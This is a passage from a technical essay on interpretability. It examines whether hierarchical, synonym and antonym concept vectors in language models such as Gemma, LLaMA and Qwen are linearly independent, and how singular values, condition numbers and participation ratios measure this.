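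v(parent) = w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ, with wᵢ = ‖v(parent)‖²/‖vᵢ‖².

Taking the inner product of both sides with the parent shows that the weights add up to 1, so the parent is a weighted average of its children. In the table's second row, the squared lengths are 4 for animal and 8 for each child, and both weights are 0.5. A parent and a complete set of its children are therefore linearly dependent, even though every step is orthogonal to the parent.

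If the list of children is incomplete, the rule doesn't apply. Suppose the list has mammals and birds but no fish. A fish word has a positive inner product with the animal vector and zero with the mammal and bird vectors, so the animal vector can't be a weighted sum of the other two. One animal word outside all the listed children is enough to make the vectors independent.

More generally, write a table with one row for each word and one column for each category, and enter 1 where the word belongs to the category and 0 elsewhere. If the membership conditions hold exactly and the token vectors span the space, the concept vectors are linearly dependent exactly when the columns of this table are. Dependence can then arise without any parent on the list. If every animal is either a mammal or a bird, and also either wild or tame, then the mammal and bird columns add up to the same column as wild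 and tame. (Categories that overlap like this form a lattice instead of a tree.)

The table also limits how widely the exact theory can apply. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens, and one can group them into far more than 2,048 categories with independent columns. At most 2,048 of these could have exact vectors.

If a few of a parent concept's words belong to none of its children, the parent and child vectors are linearly independent but may be close to dependent. If the word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, each concept vector would be the mean of its word vectors, as with the pet, dog and cat centroids. In the combination of child vectors closest to the parent vector, each child's weight would be its share of the parent's words. If the children covered 90% of those words, the part of the parent vector outside the children's span would have 10% of the parent vector's squared length.

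Park and colleagues describe the vectors for animal, mammal and bird as strongly co-linear. They suggest that interpretability methods look for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal instead, and expect these to be cleanly separated. The new vectors have the same span as the originals, so the change can't make a dependent set independent. It makes the differences orthogonal to the parent vector, but not to each other. In the table's first row, the two differences are (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), which point in opposite directions.

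### WordNet categories in Gemma and LLaMA-3

In their experiments, Park and colleagues left out WordNet categories with fewer than 50 words and merged each parent that had only one child with that child. The omitted categories have no vectors, so many parents' lists of children are probably incomplete, and for those lists the partition rule doesn't imply a linear dependence.

Their estimates passed the membership test on held-out words in Gemma-2B. They also tested whether adding a unit vector for a broad contrast leaves a narrower contrast unchanged. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all pairs of words.

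| Vector added | Change for its own contrast | Narrower contrast | Change for the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

On average the narrower contrasts hardly change, as the theory predicts, but individual pairs do. A change of 1.2 in log-odds multiplies the odds between a particular mammal word and a particular reptile word by about 3. Any direction of length 1 would produce a change of roughly this size, because after whitening, the difference between its inner products with two random tokens has a standard deviation of 1.4. The large changes for the broad contrasts also come partly from the fitting, since the team used the same words to estimate the vectors and to measure the effect.

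They then compared the cosine similarity between category vectors with the distance between the categories in WordNet. Categories close together in the hierarchy had similar vectors, including siblings such as mammal and bird. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, parents and children stayed similar because they still had words in common, but siblings became nearly orthogonal. The similarity between siblings therefore depends on what the words mean. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were much the same.

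If the membership conditions held exactly, sibling vectors would be almost orthogonal, although Park and colleagues expected them to be similar because each contains the animal vector. After whitening, the inner product of two concept vectors equals the covariance, over the whole vocabulary, between the words' inner products with one vector and with the other. Mammals and birds have no words in common, so with exact membership this covariance would be slightly negative. In the table of invented vectors, (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0) share the animal part, but their specific parts cancel its contribution to the inner product.

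Clearly positive cosines between sibling vectors therefore mean that some words have positive inner products with the vectors of categories they don't belong to. For instance, bird words may score above zero on the mammal vector. The held-out test could easily miss this because it compared a category's words with random words, few of which belong to a sibling category. Since membership is inexact, the partition rule can hold only approximately in Gemma, and a complete list of children need not produce an exact dependence.

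### Random groups and shuffled words

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the orthogonality and the simplices are not evidence about language. They ran Park and colleagues' code on a set of emotion categories, which included opposites such as joy and sadness, and on five categories of roughly 100 random words each. Both sets produced much the same plots as the animal categories had. The animal categories also produced similar plots when the team replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

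These results are to be expected in 2,048 dimensions. For any hundred linearly independent word vectors, there is always a vector that has the same inner product with all of them, whatever the words mean. Random vectors are also nearly orthogonal, so other words mostly score near zero. Any five random vectors in a space this large are linearly independent and form a simplex, so finding a simplex is not evidence of a natural category.

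The team also gives an invented hierarchy of six letters whose vectors are orthogonal after whitening. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and each is also its own category. If the blegg vector is the sum a + b + c, as they write it, the parent–child statement fails, because the inner product of the parent with a is 1 while the parent's squared length is 3. With the mean (a + b + c)/3, all the orthogonality statements hold, so the example supports their argument. The example then also satisfies the partition rule, since blegg is the mean of its three children. Both the orthogonality and the linear dependence follow from how the letters are grouped, even though the letters have no meaning.

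The emotion example is less convincing. A member of Park's group replied online that the critics' plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated from the critics' word lists, joy and sadness had a cosine of 0.22, about ten times the chance level, so these opposites were not orthogonal. The cosine between sadness and sadness − joy was 0.68, whereas the hierarchical pattern would require zero.

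In a revision of the paper, the group also added controls for the main prediction, that child − parent is orthogonal to parent. One control used a random category as the parent, and the cosine was far from zero. This answers the objection that everything is orthogonal in high dimensions. Unrelated categories with orthogonal vectors z and r of equal length would fail the test, because the cosine between z − r and r is −0.71.

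The other control shuffled the unembedding vectors but kept the word lists. The cosine was still near zero, so the orthogonality did not require meaningful categories. It arises because the child's words are all among the parent's words. If the word vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the mean of a parent's N words has squared length 1/N, and its inner product with the mean of any subset of those words is also 1/N. The difference between the two means is then orthogonal to the parent's mean.

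To remove this effect, the team estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of its category's words. The shuffled cosine moved to about −0.2, while the real one stayed near zero. Incomplete overlap between the samples produces a shuffled cosine of this size. If the word vectors were orthogonal, it would be −0.24 for a child with half of the parent's words and −0.14 for a child with a fifth of them.

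The difference between −0.2 and zero does depend on meaning, but orthogonality adds little evidence beyond the membership test. If words left out of the parent's sample still score about 1 on the parent vector, as the earlier test found, then a child vector estimated from such words will also have about the right inner product with the parent.

Golechha and colleagues are therefore right that the simplices also appear for arbitrary groups, as does orthogonality when the word lists are complete. Their examples don't explain why held-out animal words score like the other animal words, or why sibling concepts overlap. None of these tests measures whether the WordNet vectors are linearly independent. With 957 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, even vectors for meaningless groups could be linearly independent.

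### A geometry from word co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart derive a similar pattern from the assumption that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. Distance is the number of steps along the WordNet tree, so "bird" is one step from "animal" and two from "fish". For each pair of words, they compared how often the two appeared together with how often this would be expected from their individual frequencies. On average, this statistic fell roughly exponentially with distance, with a fitted curve of 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance).

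In word2vec, a method for training word embeddings, such statistics approximately determine the inner products between the vectors. For a regular tree with two branches at every node, Nava and Wyart prove that the principal components then follow the hierarchy. The first component varies only with depth. The next components separate the broadest branches (plants and animals), and later ones separate finer branches (birds and fish, flowers and trees).

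The test used trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each root word. In both word2vec and Gemma-2B, the leading directions matched the prediction much better than they did after shuffling. The Gemma results were similar with and without whitening, so whitening can't have produced them.

The team also repeated Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on word vectors built from the exponential curve alone. The steps from parent to child were again nearly orthogonal to the parent, but not exactly so even without noise. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but doesn't arise because it is useful. Their calculation shows that co-occurrence is enough to create the pattern, but not that Gemma learned it this way, because the theory covers word2vec and not the training of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

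For linear independence, the exponential curve has a clear consequence. Scaled to length 1, two word vectors at distance m have a cosine of ρᵐ, where ρ = e^(−1.235) ≈ 0.29. For n words that form a tree, the Gram determinant is then

(1 − ρ²)ⁿ⁻¹.

This value is 0.84 for "animal", "bird" and "fish", and 0.29 for a tree of 15 words. It is never zero, so in this model the vectors for all the words in a hierarchy are linearly independent.

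The determinant shrinks as the tree grows, but the vectors don't get arbitrarily close to linear dependence. On a tree with two branches per node, any weighted sum of the vectors whose squared weights add up to 1 has a length of at least about 0.67, however many words there are. For orthogonal vectors, the length is exactly 1. The vectors for words in a hierarchy can therefore overlap systematically and still be far from linearly dependent, as long as the space has at least one dimension per word. With only 2,048 dimensions, any set of more than 2,048 word vectors is linearly dependent.

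These vectors belong to single words, but a category vector combines many words. If each category vector is the mean of its words' vectors, the membership table again determines whether the category vectors are independent. The word "animal" belongs to the category of animals but not to mammals, birds or fish, so including it in the parent's list keeps the parent vector independent of its children's vectors. Without it, if the children cover all the other words, the parent vector is exactly a weighted mean of the children's vectors.

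### Linear maps in the middle layers

All the tests so far used the vectors of single tokens at the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied the internal representations of names that span several tokens in four Llama and Qwen models. They covered five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

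Their method starts from a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". It approximates the model's computation between two layers by a linear map,

activation for the parent ≈ W × activation for the child + b.

The matrix W is an average, over many examples, of how the parent's activation responds to small changes in the child's. Applying an approximate inverse of the map to the parent's activation gives a concept vector for "part of Japan" in the child's activation space. The team fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy.

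They tested the vectors on branches that the maps had not been trained on. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only examples for which the model itself gave the correct parent. They counted a parent as detected when the correct parent's vector had the largest inner product with the child's activation. For steering, they subtracted the correct parent's vector, added another parent's, and counted how often the other parent became the more likely answer. The table gives the range of results across the five domains in Llama-3.1-8B.

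| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the children's activations | 29–47% | 5–42% |
| Linear classifier | 36–72% | 20–58% |
| Linear map | 52–93% | 35–67% |

The linear map did best in every domain, even though the classifier had seen some of the test data. Steering made the model describe the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but it failed to turn LeBron James from a basketball player into a tennis player. In Qwen3-14B, detection reached 58–90% on examples that all four models knew, while steering succeeded in only 12–55% of cases. So a parent that is easy to detect linearly is not always easy to change by adding a vector.

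Detection and steering worked best when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models with roughly 3,000 to 5,000. All the vectors from one such map lie in a subspace of that size, so at most 250 of them can be linearly independent. The location data contain 263 country-level entries before filtering. If all of them had vectors from one map of rank 250, the vectors would be dependent because there are more than 250 of them. The 22 regions and five continents are few enough that their vectors could be independent.

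This limit partly reflects the method, because the team chose the rank. Inverting W greatly amplifies noise in the directions where W has little effect, so adding those directions can lower the scores even if they carry some information about the hierarchy. The peak at 150 to 250 dimensions shows how many were useful for this method, but the model may use more.

The subspaces also differed between domains. A map trained on one domain often detected parents in another, but steering across domains mostly failed. The vectors were still arranged similarly across domains. On a measure that compares the shapes of two sets of points, the average distance was 1.88 between hierarchical domains and 4.87 between these domains and nouns from ordinary texts. Domains can have similar arrangements without using the same directions, just as two triangles in different planes can have the same shape.

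If the five subspaces were completely separate, so that no direction in one could be built by combining directions from the other four, linear dependence could arise only within a domain. A researcher could then test each domain separately, such as locations or organisms. Llama-3.1-8B has enough dimensions for this, since five 250-dimensional subspaces need 1,250 of its 4,096. Low overlap between the subspaces makes complete separation plausible but doesn't prove it.

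Locations would also be a good test of the partition rule, because every Asian country belongs to exactly one region of Asia. The vectors from this study don't provide that test, because the vector for Asia describes what its regions have in common, the vector for Eastern Asia describes what its countries have in common, and the two come from different maps. The test would require estimating both vectors from the same set of countries, with separate samples for each so that shared examples don't create the dependence.

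## Testing synonyms and antonyms

Perfect synonyms would have parallel concept vectors, and any list with two parallel vectors is linearly dependent. Real synonyms are rarely perfect. "Purchase" is more formal than "buy", "coach" can also mean a trainer while "bus" can't, and one word of a pair is often much rarer than the other. If a model represents any of these differences, the two vectors point in slightly different directions and are linearly independent. But noise in the estimates has the same effect, so a cosine of 0.9 could come from two concepts or from one concept estimated twice.

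### One concept or two

A researcher can separate these cases by splitting the data. Given many texts for "buy" and many for "purchase", the researcher divides each collection randomly in half and computes a vector from each half. The cosine between the two "buy" vectors measures the noise. If both words express one concept, the cosine between a "buy" vector and a "purchase" vector should be about as high.

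If the errors in the four vectors are independent, the researcher can also correct the cosine between the words for noise:

true cosine ≈ (cosine between the words) / √(r₁r₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between the two halves for each word. Suppose both are 0.92. If the cosine between the words is also 0.92, the estimated true cosine is 1, and there is no sign of a second concept. If the cosine between the words is 0.80, the estimate is 0.87, which puts the true vectors about 30 degrees apart.

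An estimate such as 0.98 could still be below 1 by chance. To check, the researcher can pool the texts for both words, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the cosine between the groups' vectors. Repeating this a thousand times shows which cosines occur when the texts are grouped without regard to word. If the real cosine is lower than almost all of these, the words have different vectors.

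Comparing vectors from random halves of the data doesn't reveal errors that both halves share. Scherbakov and colleagues' halves gave almost identical vectors, so with that much data the test would count almost any change of direction as a new concept. But the direction also changes when the concept stays the same, as it did between their two generating models and across languages and genres. The median cosine was about 0.95 between a vector from one language and a vector from the other four, and about 0.92 between one genre and the other nine. Sampling noise alone would give at least about 0.98 in both cases. A cosine of 0.9 between "buy" in news reports and "purchase" in diaries is therefore no evidence of two concepts.

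Splitting the data by genre, author or prompt format is better, because the disagreement between the halves then includes these effects. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) give an extreme example of what a random split can miss in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They studied vectors for seven relations between words, including synonymy and antonymy. Each prompt showed a few examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold", and left the last one for the model to complete. For each prompt, they computed a function vector, the sum of the outputs of the few attention heads that most affect the answer.

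In Llama-3.1-70B, the function vectors clustered by prompt format instead of by relation. The mean cosine similarity within a format was 0.90, but vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Comparing vectors from random halves of the open-ended prompts would not have revealed this, because they would have been similar. Prompt format also affected steering. When the team tried to make the model give the opposite of "salty", the antonym vector from French prompts favoured French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly favoured an opening bracket. The team then built vectors from heads whose outputs grouped by relation across formats. These vectors favoured "sweet" whichever format they came from, but their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors used in the format they were built from.

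### Why hot and cold can be close

Language models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in similar contexts, such as "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" (Tosun, Ezerceli et al., 2026, *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*). A method that places words with similar contexts close together will therefore place "hot" near "cold" instead of giving them vectors that point in opposite directions. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that the same happens with members of one category, such as cat and dog, and that later studies report the problem in transformer embeddings too.

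To build a collection of Turkish synonyms and antonyms, Tosun and colleagues grouped about 110,000 terms by the cosines between their word vectors. They expected antonyms to land in the same groups as synonyms. Because the cosines could not separate the two, they used a language model to sort the pairs within each group.

### Topic and polarity

The similarity and the opposition fit together if each vector has two parts:

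hot = t + p
cold = t − p

The shared topic t represents what the words have in common, such as temperature, and the polarity p represents the contrast. Any two vectors can be written this way, with t = (hot + cold)/2 and p = (hot − cold)/2. The inner product of t and p is a quarter of |hot|² − |cold|², so they are orthogonal exactly when the two original vectors have the same length. In that case

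cosine(hot, cold) = (|t|² − |p|²) / (|t|² + |p|²).

If t has length 2 and p has length 1, then in coordinates hot is (2, 1) and cold is (2, −1), and their cosine is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. Neither is a multiple of the other, so they are linearly independent and form a basis of the plane they span.

| Length of t relative to p | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 14 | 0.99 |

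The formula also applies to synonyms, for which p is short. The split-half test shows whether p is longer than noise alone would make it.

Subtracting t from both vectors leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites and so span only one dimension. Centring a list of two concepts always has this effect, as it did with the dog and cat texts. The subtraction also removes the information that both words are about temperature.

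Adding a vector to the list can also make the list linearly dependent. For example, hot, cold and hot − cold are three vectors in a two-dimensional plane, since hot − cold is 2p, or (0, 2). A researcher who wants a vector for the contrast can replace hot and cold with t and p, which are independent and span the same plane.

The vectors for several pairs of antonyms can be linearly dependent even if the two vectors in each pair are independent. Suppose good and bad differ along the same direction as happy and sad, and as kind and cruel. The six vectors are then combinations of three topic vectors and one polarity vector, so they span at most four dimensions. Real pairs probably share only part of their polarity, which would bring the vectors closer to dependence without making them exactly dependent.

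Scherbakov and colleagues measured both parts in Qwen3-8B for their 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts. To get t for each pair, they averaged the two poles' mean activations and subtracted the mean over all stories. The difference between the poles is 2p. The directions of t and p were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.00 at every layer. In the middle layers, the median ratio of the length of t to that of 2p was 0.95, so t was typically about 1.9 times as long as p. The formula then gives a cosine of about 0.57 between opposite poles, close to the invented example.

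That figure depends on the reference and on the texts. The reference here is the mean over all stories, which are about AI safety. A reference further from these topics would make t longer and the cosine higher. In the earlier example of calm and anxiety, the two vectors relative to neutral words were (2, −2, 3) and (−2, 2, 3). Their shared topic, emotion, has length 3 and the polarity has length about 2.8, so the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.06. A cosine between antonyms therefore means little unless the researcher states which reference they subtracted.

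### Pushing antonyms apart

In 2016, Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues proposed counter-fitting, a way to repair word embeddings. It takes already trained word vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms, then moves the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms farther apart. Tosun and colleagues point out that someone must first compile the lists.

In the example, the cosine between hot and cold falls from 0.6 to 0 if the adjustment makes p as long as t. The lower cosine can help an application that must not confuse the two words, but it doesn't show whether a model's own concept vectors form a basis, because the new angle comes partly from the word lists.

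### One concept with two opposites

Many words have more than one opposite. The opposite of "old" is "young" for people and "new" for objects. Suppose one coordinate represents the age of living things and another the age of objects, with old at (1, 1), young at (−1, 0) and new at (0, −1). Then

old − young = (2, 1)
old − new = (1, 2).

The cosine between these is 0.8, so they are 37 degrees apart although both are vectors for "old". They differ by young − new, since the first term of each subtraction cancels. With real texts, the difference can be larger because the examples of "old" will also differ, with grandparents on one list and furniture on the other.

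Polarity is therefore a property of a pair of words. The two vectors for "old" are linearly independent, so a basis can include both.

The choice of opposite also matters when testing synonyms. If one data set contrasts "courage" with "cowardice" and another contrasts "bravery" with "caution", the two vectors may differ because of the opposites. A fair comparison uses the same opposite, or the same neutral reference, for both words.

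### Cosines in current models

Few studies seem to have measured antonym cosines directly in current models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compared cosines for synonyms, antonyms and random words from WordNet in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly before the first layer, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the average cosines also became almost the same for all three groups, though a slight difference returned at Llama's last layer.

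The activations still contained information about the relations, even though the cosines were similar. Diera and Scherp also trained linear probes to sort word pairs into five classes: synonyms, antonyms, broader terms, narrower terms and unrelated words. At Llama's best layer, the probes reached 98% accuracy on antonyms and 74% on synonyms, compared with 20% for guessing. Synonyms were the hardest class in all three models. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) describes how a light non-linear projection of older word embeddings cleanly separated the cosines of synonyms from those of antonyms. Both results fit the decomposition, because a short polarity vector barely affects the cosine but can still be easy to detect.

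However, the nearly equal cosines may come from averaging the activations over all tokens. Diera and Scherp describe doing this for their probes, and they may have done the same for the cosines. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that this kind of averaging gives a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any two words in causal models, which predict each token from the preceding ones.

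The paper traces this to a single early token. That token's activation is large enough to dominate the average whatever the words are, so the paper leaves out the first position. In the decomposition, the token adds a huge shared part to t. A more informative measurement would leave out the first token, subtract a stated reference and report how well the halves agree for each word.

### The relation-geometry study

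In a larger study, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether a word's synonyms and antonyms lie in regions of their own. They took nouns from 352 articles in which annotators had marked each word's WordNet sense, and formed about 2.7 million pairs of word occurrences. The pairs covered synonymy, antonymy, four hierarchical or part–whole relations, and a control class of unrelated words.

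For each relation r, their probe learns a matrix W and scores two activations a and b as

score for r = aᵀWb.

The probe predicts the relation with the highest score. For a given word a, the vector Wᵀa defines a direction, and words in relation r to a should lie far along it. The team used different words for training and testing. They left out pairs from the same sentence and synonym pairs that were forms of the same word, such as "bird" and "birds".

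They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct predictions with the share of true cases that the probe finds. They subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors to remove what a probe can learn just from how often each relation occurs. They compared three language models to fastText word embeddings.

| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
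|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Broader term | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

All scores for synonyms were low, and no language model scored much higher than fastText. For antonyms, fastText scored highest, but it led LLaMA by only 0.01, and the data contained just 137 pairs of antonym senses. The team also checked whether the probe detected a relation in both orders, as it should for synonyms and antonyms. On this measure, fastText scored 0.12 for antonyms and LLaMA 0.05, while no model exceeded 0.02 for synonyms.

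Cao and colleagues suggest that fastText does well because antonymy depends on particular words as well as their meanings. Context may also obscure synonymy. They describe a 2021 test by Marcos Garcia that replaced "coach" in "we're going to the airport by coach" with "bus" or "bicycle". In BERT, the synonym was closer than the other replacement to the original word in fewer than half of the cases.

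The study did not measure linear dependence or cosines, so the low scores don't show that synonym or antonym vectors are linearly dependent. The low antonym scores may mean that the direction of polarity differs from pair to pair. In the example with hot at (2, 1) and cold at (2, −1), a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and reverses the second gives hot and cold a score of 5, and hot paired with itself a score of 3. One matrix can do this for all antonyms only if their polarities lie in a common subspace, separate from the topics. If each pair has its own polarity direction, a probe can't learn the directions for new words from the training pairs.

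This may also explain why antonyms were the easiest relation for Diera and Scherp but among the hardest for Cao and colleagues. Diera and Scherp put both words into one prompt, such as "The word hot relates to cold", so the model could process them together before the probe read its activations. Cao and colleagues took the two words from different sentences, so only the probe could compare them. Their design is closer to estimating each concept vector separately and then testing the set.

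## Measuring how many dimensions a set of concept vectors occupies

Comparing concept vectors in pairs can miss linear dependence, but researchers can test a whole list at once by computing its singular values. The singular values also show how much the vectors overlap on average and how close they are to being linearly dependent.

### Three numbers from the singular values

The calculation has four steps:

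1. Estimate all k vectors at the same layer with the same method, and scale each to length 1.
2. Stack them as the rows of a matrix with k rows and d columns.
3. Compute the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ.
4. Repeat the calculation with k random vectors as a control.

Each singular value belongs to a direction in activation space, or mode, and the modes are orthogonal to one another. The squared singular value is the sum of the vectors' squared components along that mode. Because every vector has length 1, the squares add up to k. Three numbers summarise them:

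- The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero. The vectors are linearly independent if it equals k.
- The condition number is σ₁/σₖ. If an activation in the span changes by 1%, its coordinates can change by up to 1% times this number.
- The participation ratio is (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, a measure of the effective number of dimensions. If D singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly D.

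Here are the results for the earlier example of formality, politeness and past tense:

| Set | Exact rank | Condition number | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, politeness, past tense | 3 | 3 | 2.10 |
| Formality, politeness, deference | 2 | infinite | 1.80 |
| The same, with an error of 0.001 in deference | 3 | about 3,300 | 1.80 |

The tiny error raises the rank from 2 to 3 but leaves the participation ratio at 1.80. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this stability as the reason the ratio has become popular. Only the condition number shows that the vectors in the third set, though linearly independent, are nearly dependent.

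For vectors of length 1, the participation ratio depends on nothing but the average squared cosine c² between different vectors:

participation ratio = k / (1 + (k − 1)c²).

The participation ratio therefore measures overlap, and a low value doesn't imply that the vectors are nearly linearly dependent. Suppose 1,036 unit vectors each have 24% of their squared length along one common direction and the other 76% along an axis of their own. Their participation ratio is only about 17, but they would still be a usable basis for their span, because their condition number is only 18 and each vector is at least 0.87 away from every weighted sum of the others.

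Principal component analysis subtracts the mean vector before the same calculation. This makes sense for centroids, which may share a large offset. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) centres text embeddings because their mean direction otherwise dominates the result. For difference vectors, centring makes the result depend on the order of subtraction in each pair. Replacing calm − anxious with anxious − calm changes the mean of the set but none of the uncentred singular values.

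### Noise and sample size

As with the deference vector, sampling errors point in different directions for different concepts, so almost any set of up to d estimated vectors has full rank. Software treats very small singular values as zero, but its threshold is set for rounding errors, which are usually much smaller than sampling errors.

Comparing the smallest singular value with the noise is more informative. In the Feature Stories data of Scherbakov and colleagues, vectors computed from two halves of the stories have a cosine of about 0.994. This implies that noise makes up about 0.3% of the squared length of a vector computed from all the stories, so the noise is about 0.05 times as long as the vector. If a weighted sum of the true vectors were exactly zero, with squared weights adding up to 1, the same sum of the estimated vectors would have a length of about 0.05. A truly dependent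 set should therefore have a smallest singular value of about 0.05 or less.

Noise also raises the participation ratio. Noise that is roughly equal in all directions pulls the ratio towards d (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). By the formula above, the noise in Feature Stories vectors estimated from only eight stories per side would raise a participation ratio from 10.3 to about 53. *Through the Looking Glass* and Chun and colleagues correct for this by splitting the data and multiplying estimates from different halves, so that independent errors cancel on average.

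A short list of concepts has the opposite effect, because k vectors can't have a participation ratio above k. For a random sample of k concepts from a larger collection, and with all d coordinates known, the result of Chun and colleagues becomes approximately

1/measured ratio = 1/k + 1/true ratio.

If the true ratio is 20, a sample of 32 concepts gives about 12 and a sample of 1,036 gives 19.6, so the ratios of two lists are comparable only if the lists are the same size. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) handles this by drawing 50 random subsets of equal size from a larger set and averaging a similar measure over them.

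### The modes of Feature Stories

Scherbakov and colleagues stacked their 1,036 vectors at layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and found a participation ratio of 10.3. Random vectors would give about 827. A ratio of 10.3 corresponds to a typical absolute cosine of 0.31 between two vectors, compared with 0.016 for random directions.

The vectors extend beyond the figure of 10.3 dimensions. Four modes account for 50% of the sum of the squared singular values and six account for 64%, but reaching 90% takes 46. The remaining 10% is more than thirty times the share that noise would contribute, so the vectors extend beyond those 46 dimensions too.

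These shares also put a lower limit on the condition number. The leading mode accounts for 23.8% of the total and the 990 smallest modes together account for about 10%, so the condition number is at least 48, compared with about 3 for 1,036 random vectors. The shares don't show how small the smallest singular value is, so it remains open whether all 1,036 vectors are linearly independent by more than the noise.

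Scherbakov and colleagues named the six leading modes after the concepts with the largest positive and negative cosines to them. The table lists the modes in Llama-3.1-8B, each with one strongly aligned concept.

| Mode | Share of squared length | Example | Cosine with the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 22.8% | Earning trust vs breaking trust | 0.90 |
| Order and boundaries | 12.6% | Protocols vs improvisation | 0.81 |
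| Authenticity | 10.0% | Revealing true preferences vs masking them | 0.78 |
| Self-expansion | 6.2% | Seeking influence vs avoiding it | 0.74 |
| Epistemic humility | 5.8% | Noting uncertainty vs claiming certainty | 0.70 |
| Traditionalism | 3.7% | Conformity vs independence | 0.64 |

Valence is the contrast between good and bad. To check this reading, the team computed a direction from Amazon reviews, five stars minus one star. In the middle layers, this direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the mean of the concept vectors, which closely follows the leading mode. That is far above chance, but the two directions share only about 9% of their squared length, so satisfaction with a product is related to the leading mode but not identical to it. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found independent support in emotion vectors, whose first principal component correlated at 0.89 with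 how positive the model itself rated each emotion.

Valence alone doesn't explain the low participation ratio. Without the leading mode, it would rise only to about 14.

### Agreement across models

Activation spaces of different models have different coordinates, so the team compared modes by how strongly each concept aligns with them. All six modes matched in the same order, and these alignments correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 between Qwen3-8B and the other two models, gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. Each concept's cosines to the other 1,035 concepts also agreed between models, with a median rank correlation of 0.987. The correlation was lowest for procedural concepts, such as "exact closed-form solution" at 0.868, and exceeded 0.994 for "active listening".

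Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that, for broad questions about which concepts are neighbours, one of these models can be used in place of the others. But all three models read the same stories, so some of the agreement may come from the texts. Word counts alone separated the two sides of a pair almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.986 in the English stories, and related concepts probably share many of the words that separate the sides. Computing the same table of cosines from word counts would show how much of the agreement arises without a language model.

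*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) shows that the choice of stories used to compute emotion vectors can matter. In both models it tested, the second principal component of the vectors tracked arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is) more than twice as well with stories written by Gemma as with stories written by another model, Apertus.

### Close neighbours

Some Feature Stories vectors nearly coincide. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for "warmth vs coldness" has a cosine of 0.943 with "empathy vs indifference" (an angle of 19 degrees) and 0.850 with "care vs harm". Its median cosine with the other concepts is 0.163.

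The team tested whether such neighbours could be two noisy estimates of one vector. For every concept, they compared the distance to its nearest neighbour with the noise in its own direction, measuring both as the sine of an angle. They used separate halves of the stories so that shared noise couldn't make two concepts look alike. The distance was more than 2.4 times the noise for every concept in all three models. For warmth and empathy, the distance is 0.33, more than four times the typical noise of about 0.07.

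The 1,036 directions are thus distinct at this level of precision. They may not have distinct meanings, though, because comparing halves of the data misses errors that both halves share. The test also doesn't show that the set is linearly independent, because it compares each vector with only one other.

The corresponding test for a basis measures how much of each vector remains after subtracting the weighted sum of all the others that best approximates it. For unit vectors, the squared length of this remainder is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse Gram matrix. For politeness in the earlier example, the squared length is 0.36, so the remainder has length 0.6. A remainder close to the noise level would mean that the concept's vector adds nothing measurable to the span of the others.

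### How the list of concepts affects the count

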